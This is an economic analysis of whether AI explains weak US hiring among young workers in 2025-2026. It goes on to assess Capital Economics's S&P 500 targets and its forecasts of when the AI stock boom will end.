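Capital Economics has argued that AI was not the main cause of weak hiring. Its *AI and the macro outlook* (2025), published a year before Maher's note, summarised a report in which Vicky Redwood examined whether employers were replacing junior staff with AI. She accepted that young workers had suffered most, but the timing and geography did not fit that explanation. Youth unemployment had risen most in Canada and some European countries, including France, which were not leading the AI boom. In the United States, the unemployment rate for recent graduates had overtaken the general rate in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

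Redwood also found little consistent evidence of mass displacement, even in occupations exposed to AI, such as information technology. The firm blamed slower hiring in general, a growing supply of graduates, and overhiring by technology companies after the pandemic. It concluded that AI's overall effect on employment was "probably still small".

One of her arguments is that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should rise sharply, but in most rich countries it had been flat or falling. This argument is weaker for the United States, which was the exception. In a later podcast episode, Capital Economics presented recent US productivity gains as evidence of AI's impact. Those gains don't prove that workers lost their jobs, since AI can also help existing staff produce more.

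The best-known evidence that AI has hurt young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used data on millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll processor. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and followed employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to workers in less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

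The 13% figure accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, so it doesn't simply reflect struggling firms that cut jobs throughout the company. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. Over-hiring after the pandemic could still explain some of the decline, but the result held when the economists left out technology companies.

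Other studies from 2025 found little or no effect on workers as a whole. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used AI chatbots, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab compared how quickly Americans were moving between occupations with the pace after earlier technologies, such as the internet, and found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

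These findings are compatible because a large effect on one small group can barely change a national total. If a fifth of the 14.7 million workers aged 20 to 24 are in highly exposed occupations, a 13% drop among them would be about 380,000 jobs, or 12,000 a month over the period the Stanford study covers. That loss would be serious for those workers, but it would account for only about a ninth of Kelly's monthly gap of 107,000 jobs. All three studies also used data from before the year of weak hiring that he is trying to explain, and AI models have improved greatly since.

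Industry figures show a similar pattern. In the 12 months to September 2026, the information industry, which includes software publishers and broadcasters, lost 120,000 jobs, and financial companies lost 107,000. Both losses are well outside the margin of error. Yet professional and business services, which also employ many people whose work AI can do, added 123,000 jobs. Even if AI caused every loss in information and finance, that would account for only about 19,000 jobs a month. AI may also have stopped other employers from adding staff, but these figures can't measure that.

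The AI investment boom also creates some jobs. Manufacturers added 13,000 in November, including 3,000 at makers of semiconductors and electronic components. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) credited AI investment with helping manufacturing.

### Low hiring, few firings

Goldman Sachs calls the job market "low-hire, low-fire". If employers hire half as many people and also lay off half as many, the unemployment rate may hardly change. People with jobs are less likely to lose them, but people without jobs wait much longer to find one. This hurts people leaving school or university most, because they don't already have a job.

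The unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% from June to August 2026, 8.0% in September and 7.5% in October, when the rate for people aged 25 and over was 3.4%. Young people nearly always have higher unemployment, and the monthly figures for such a small group vary a lot, so the September peak alone doesn't prove that their prospects were getting worse. In October the rate fell to 6.8% for young women but rose slightly to 8.1% for young men.

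The length of time people spend out of work is stronger evidence that the unemployed are struggling. In November about 1.9 million people, 28% of the unemployed, had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. Laura Ullrich of Hiring Lab told Lichtenberg that this was the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Health care is still hiring, but that does little to help graduates trained for other work. Private education and health services added 516,000 jobs in the year to September, more than the whole economy's net gain of 496,000.

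### Scarce workers or scarce jobs

A low hiring rate can mean that employers can't find workers or that they don't want them. Other figures help to separate the two:

| Measure | If workers are scarce | If jobs are scarce | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Falls | Rises | 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier |
| Employment rate at ages 25 to 54 | Holds steady or rises | Falls | 80.7% in March, the same as the 2024 average |
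| Hourly pay | Rises faster | Rises more slowly | Up 3.0% over the year, the slowest since May 2021 |
| Long-term share of the unemployed | Falls | Rises | 28% in November, up from 27.6% in October |
| People working part-time who want full-time work | Fall | Rise | 4.8 million in October, up 339,000 in a month |

The first two measures support Kelly, and the others count against him. Pay fits his explanation least well, because employers competing for scarce workers should offer more money. Instead, wages grew more slowly than prices, which rose by 3.7% over roughly the same period. Rainey reports that Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. If Weinberg were right, it is hard to see why pay growth would be at its weakest in more than five years. Most likely, the supply of workers and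 employers' demand for them have both slowed, with supply slowing a little more.

Overall participation, the share of people aged 16 and over in the labour force, fell to 61.8% in November. This measure is harder to interpret because it falls both when people retire and when they give up looking for work. In October about six million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, up from 5.7 million in August. Only 448,000 of them counted as "discouraged", the Bureau's term for people who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them.

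Data on vacancies would be more informative, especially by occupation and experience. Employers who can't find workers leave their advertisements up, so a shortage of workers should produce many vacancies for each unemployed person. If AI were replacing people, vacancies should fall most for junior jobs in exposed occupations, while the employers' output held up. Capital Economics had already noted a sharp fall in listings for graduate and entry-level jobs in late 2025. That suggests a shortage of jobs, at least for young people, whether or not AI is the cause.

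## Capital Economics's forecasts compared with the market

On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 closed at 7,297. Capital Economics had forecast 8,250 for the end of 2026 and 6,500 for the end of 2027. The index would have to rise 13% in the last 18 trading days of 2026 to meet the first forecast. The second is 11% below the 4 December close.

### Targets and results

Capital Economics has forecast the S&P 500 since the early months of the AI boom, and was usually optimistic. The main early exception was *The implications of AI hype for asset returns*, published in June 2023. It predicted that shares would falter for the rest of 2023 as rich economies fell into recession, and that 2024 would then be "rip-roaring". The United States avoided a recession, and the S&P 500 rose by about 9% between the paper's publication and the end of 2023. The firm was right about 2024, when the index gained 23%.

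The table compares its later targets with the index at the end of each year, or on 4 December for 2026.

| Date of forecast | Target | Index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 5,500 for end-2024 | 5,882 | 6% too low |
| June 2024 | 6,000 for end-2024 | 5,882 | 2% too high |
| February 2024 | 6,500 for end-2025 | 6,845 | 5% too low |
| June 2024 | 7,000 for end-2025 | 6,845 | 2% too high |
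| April 2025 | 5,500 for end-2025 | 6,845 | 20% too low |
| Autumn 2025 | 7,250 for end-2026 | 7,297 so far | 1% too low |
| Late 2025 | 8,000 for end-2026 | 7,297 so far | 10% too high |
| June and September 2026 | 8,250 for end-2026 | 7,297 so far | 13% too high |

The forecasts of June 2024 were very good. In *Why we expect the S&P 500 to thrive in 2025*, Capital Economics called its forecast of 6,000 for the index "pretty much on the money", which is fair. It also mentioned that the data company LSEG had named it the most accurate forecaster of major share indices for two years running. That award measures the accuracy of forecasts of index levels, so a firm can win it without spotting the end of a boom.

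In April 2025 Capital Economics cut its target from 7,000, which would have been within about 2% of the result, to 5,500. Its *Tariffs to limit any upside for equities* gave two reasons. President Trump had announced higher tariffs than the firm expected, and "a recent shift in the AI narrative" had made it less confident that the big technology companies would lift the index.

Something similar may be happening with the forecasts for 2026. In autumn 2025, Capital Economics' *US tech to keep leading the way* set a target of 7,250 for the index. The firm raised it to 8,000 in *AI boom has further to run*, and to 8,250 in June. By early December the index was closer to 7,250 than to either later target.

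### How the date of the burst moved

Capital Economics had expected the boom to end earlier. At the start of 2024, its *Why we expect the S&P 500 to soar in 2024* said that a bubble was "unlikely to burst until end-2025", but didn't predict when it would burst. In July 2024 the firm expected the S&P 500 to peak at 7,000 in 2025, according to Business Insider's *AI will power the S&P 500 another 27% higher* (2024).

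Diana Iovanel and James Reilly suspected that the bubble would "ultimately burst beyond the end of next year", meaning after 2025. Arabian Business reported this as a forecast that it would burst in 2026, although the quoted sentence is also consistent with 2027.

Sharecafe reported that in late 2025 Jonas Goltermann thought the bubble was unlikely to burst in 2026, partly because technology companies' earnings were still strong. By February 2026, Higgins was forecasting that it would burst in 2027. Since early 2024, Capital Economics has therefore expected the boom to end in one or two years.

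Each delay to the forecast burst was the right decision at the time, although the delays look bad for the firm. Someone who sold shares at the end of 2024, fearing a burst in 2025, would have missed a 16% rise. Higgins had also warned in February 2024 that it was "impossible to know" when a bubble would burst, according to Benzinga.

The firm's claims about what stage the boom has reached are harder to defend. In May 2024, The Wealth Advisor reported Higgins's view that shares were already in a late-stage bubble and would gain another 20% before a correction. The S&P 500, then at about 5,300, had gained nearly 50% by October 2026, more than twice what he expected. Reilly used the same phrase, "late-stage bubble", in September 2026.

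### From the October peak to 4 December

Redwood's target on 6 November was probably still 6,500. Ma reported it as 12% below the index's level at the time and 17% below its peak, which would put the index at about 7,390 then and its peak at about 7,830. Those levels are consistent with the close of 7,723 on 2 October, shortly before the peak.

The rounded levels below come from percentages in press reports, and the last column uses the estimated peak of 7,830.

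| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 | Distance below peak |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | about 7,830 | 0% |
| 6 November | about 7,390 | 6% |
| Early in the week of 16 November | about 7,570 | 3% |
| 20 November | about 6,910 | 12% |
| 23 November | about 7,240 | 8% |
| 27 November | 7,297 | 7% |
| 3 December | 7,406 | 5% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 7% |

When Maher published his note on 16 November, the index had recovered more than a third of its earlier fall. It then lost about 9% in a few days, which Ma called the worst weekly loss since the early days of the Covid-19 pandemic. The fall put the S&P 500 into a correction, and the Nasdaq Composite came close to a bear market (usually a fall of at least 20%), according to CFi.CN's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters poll.

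The following Monday the index gained nearly 5%, its best day since April 2025. It rose 5.6% over the week, its biggest weekly gain since that month, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). It climbed further in early December, then lost 1.5% on Friday 4 December and finished within half a point of its close a week earlier.

The index was also within 1% of its level in late June, when Capital Economics first wrote that the rally might be near its final stages. Someone who sold shares then would have missed a gain of about 6% by October, but almost none by December.

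### What drove the falls

Of the four main causes that press reports gave for the autumn falls, doubt about AI profits is the closest to Capital Economics's argument. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than analysts had predicted. Business customers were also setting tighter limits on spending on AI tools, or using cheaper Chinese models for some work. In early December, OpenAI's revenue shortfall added to these doubts.

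Separately, Jensen Huang resigned suddenly as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before Anthropic's listing, amid a scandal over Nvidia chips that had reached China. The company then unexpectedly reinstated him, and CFi.CN links the rebound of 23 November to his return. On 3 December US senators questioned him about the chips. According to Xinhua, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% the next day after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

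If Nvidia makes up about 7% of the S&P 500, its fall on 4 December took 0.55 percentage points off the index, more than a third of that day's loss. But a scandal about where chips went is poor evidence of whether AI can earn back what companies spend on it, unless tighter export controls cut Nvidia's sales or customers delay their orders.

Capital Economics' *AI boom is increasingly on borrowed time* identifies rising interest rates, and bond yields in particular, as the main cause. Higher yields may have held down share prices over several months, but they don't explain the largest daily moves. On 27 November the ten-year Treasury yield was 4.94%, up from 4.85% two days earlier, yet shares rose 1.6%. On 4 December both the yield and shares fell.

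The war with Iran affects shares largely through interest rates. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and the price of Brent crude oil has since ranged from $72 to $114 a barrel. Expensive oil raises inflation, which gives the Federal Reserve a reason to raise rates. On 4 December investors put the chance of a rate rise at its next meeting at about 95%. Shares fell that day, but oil prices fell too, so oil can't be the reason.

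Technology shares lost more than 3.8% on 4 December, while five of the index's 11 sectors did not fall. Investors were therefore selling AI stocks in particular. Prices alone can't show how much of the selling was a response to OpenAI's revenue and how much to Nvidia's late report.

### Why a fall doesn't confirm the reasons

In June and September, Capital Economics forecast that shares would keep rising until the end of 2026 and fall in 2027. The S&P 500 instead fell about 9% within days of Maher's note. If October turns out to have been the peak, the firm will have been right that the end of the boom was near, but the peak will have come earlier than it forecast and about 5% lower.

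A forecast of a fall also has a good chance of coming true by luck. The S&P 500 has fallen by at least 10% from a peak roughly once every two years since 1950. If such corrections arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a period of t years would be:

chance = 1 − e^(−t/2)

That gives about a 53% chance of a correction in the 18 months from June 2026 to the end of 2027. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted one in June 2026 and been more likely than not to be right. A fall to 6,500 that lasted until the end of 2027 would be much less common, so it would be better evidence for the firm's view.

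Maher's stated reason for the forecast was that investors were losing their appetite for new AI shares. But demand for Anthropic's shares was strong in the same week that the market fell, which counts against that reason. The market can therefore fall after such a forecast even when the reason given for the forecast looks weak.

Even if the Nvidia affair was an accident, Reilly could argue that such large swings are a sign of froth, as he said of those in June. A market that loses 9% in a week while one company is in trouble may well be fragile. However, the rebound after Huang's return suggests that many investors had not changed their minds about AI. If overvaluation was the problem, prices should stay low after the affair is over, and analysts should start cutting their profit forecasts. In late November the strategists Reuters polled still expected S&P 500 profits to grow 16.4% in 2027.

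In August 2024, after share prices had fallen sharply, Capital Economics treated the fall as a pause in the AI boom (Ma, 2024, *Despite the stock crash, the AI-fueled bubble will soon regain momentum*). This view was correct, as the S&P 500 rose about 10% from then to the end of the year.

### What can be scored, and when

The index will very probably fall short of Capital Economics's target of 8,250 for 31 December 2026. Even two more weeks as good as the one that ended on 27 November would take it only to about 8,140. The firm may already have dropped the target. An undated summary on its website, *Equity markets have further to fall as AI equity boom unwinds*, refers to recent "tech-driven falls" and treats the boom as already ending.

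One way to judge Capital Economics's forecast of 6,500 for the end of 2027 is to compare it with the average forecast of 8,591 from the brokers Reuters surveyed. Capital Economics will have been closer if the index ends 2027 below about 7,546, the midpoint between the two. This is a generous test, because the firm forecast a fall but would still beat the brokers if the index rose 3% from its close on 4 December.

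Whether the bubble "bursts" depends on the definition. If a burst means a fall of 20% from the peak, the S&P 500 would have to drop to about 6,260, so it could end 2027 at 6,500 without the bubble having burst. Judging by valuations instead, Higgins thought in March that a bubble had arguably burst already, as Rogelberg reported in *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026), yet the index rose to a record in October.

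Capital Economics called 2027 its "best guess" for the burst, which could mean a 40% chance or an 80% chance. A published probability would make the timing easier to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave a burst in 2027 a 70% chance would score 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it didn't, while one who said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

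"In its final stages" is even harder to score, because the phrase sets no limit on how long those stages last. Higgins measures the rally from the start of 2023. When he called the bubble late-stage in May 2024, the rally was less than two-fifths over, even if it ended in October 2026. If Maher were equally early in November 2026, the boom would last until about 2033. That extreme case is consistent with the phrase but not with the date of 2027. If the S&P 500 is still setting records at the end of that year, the forecast will have failed.
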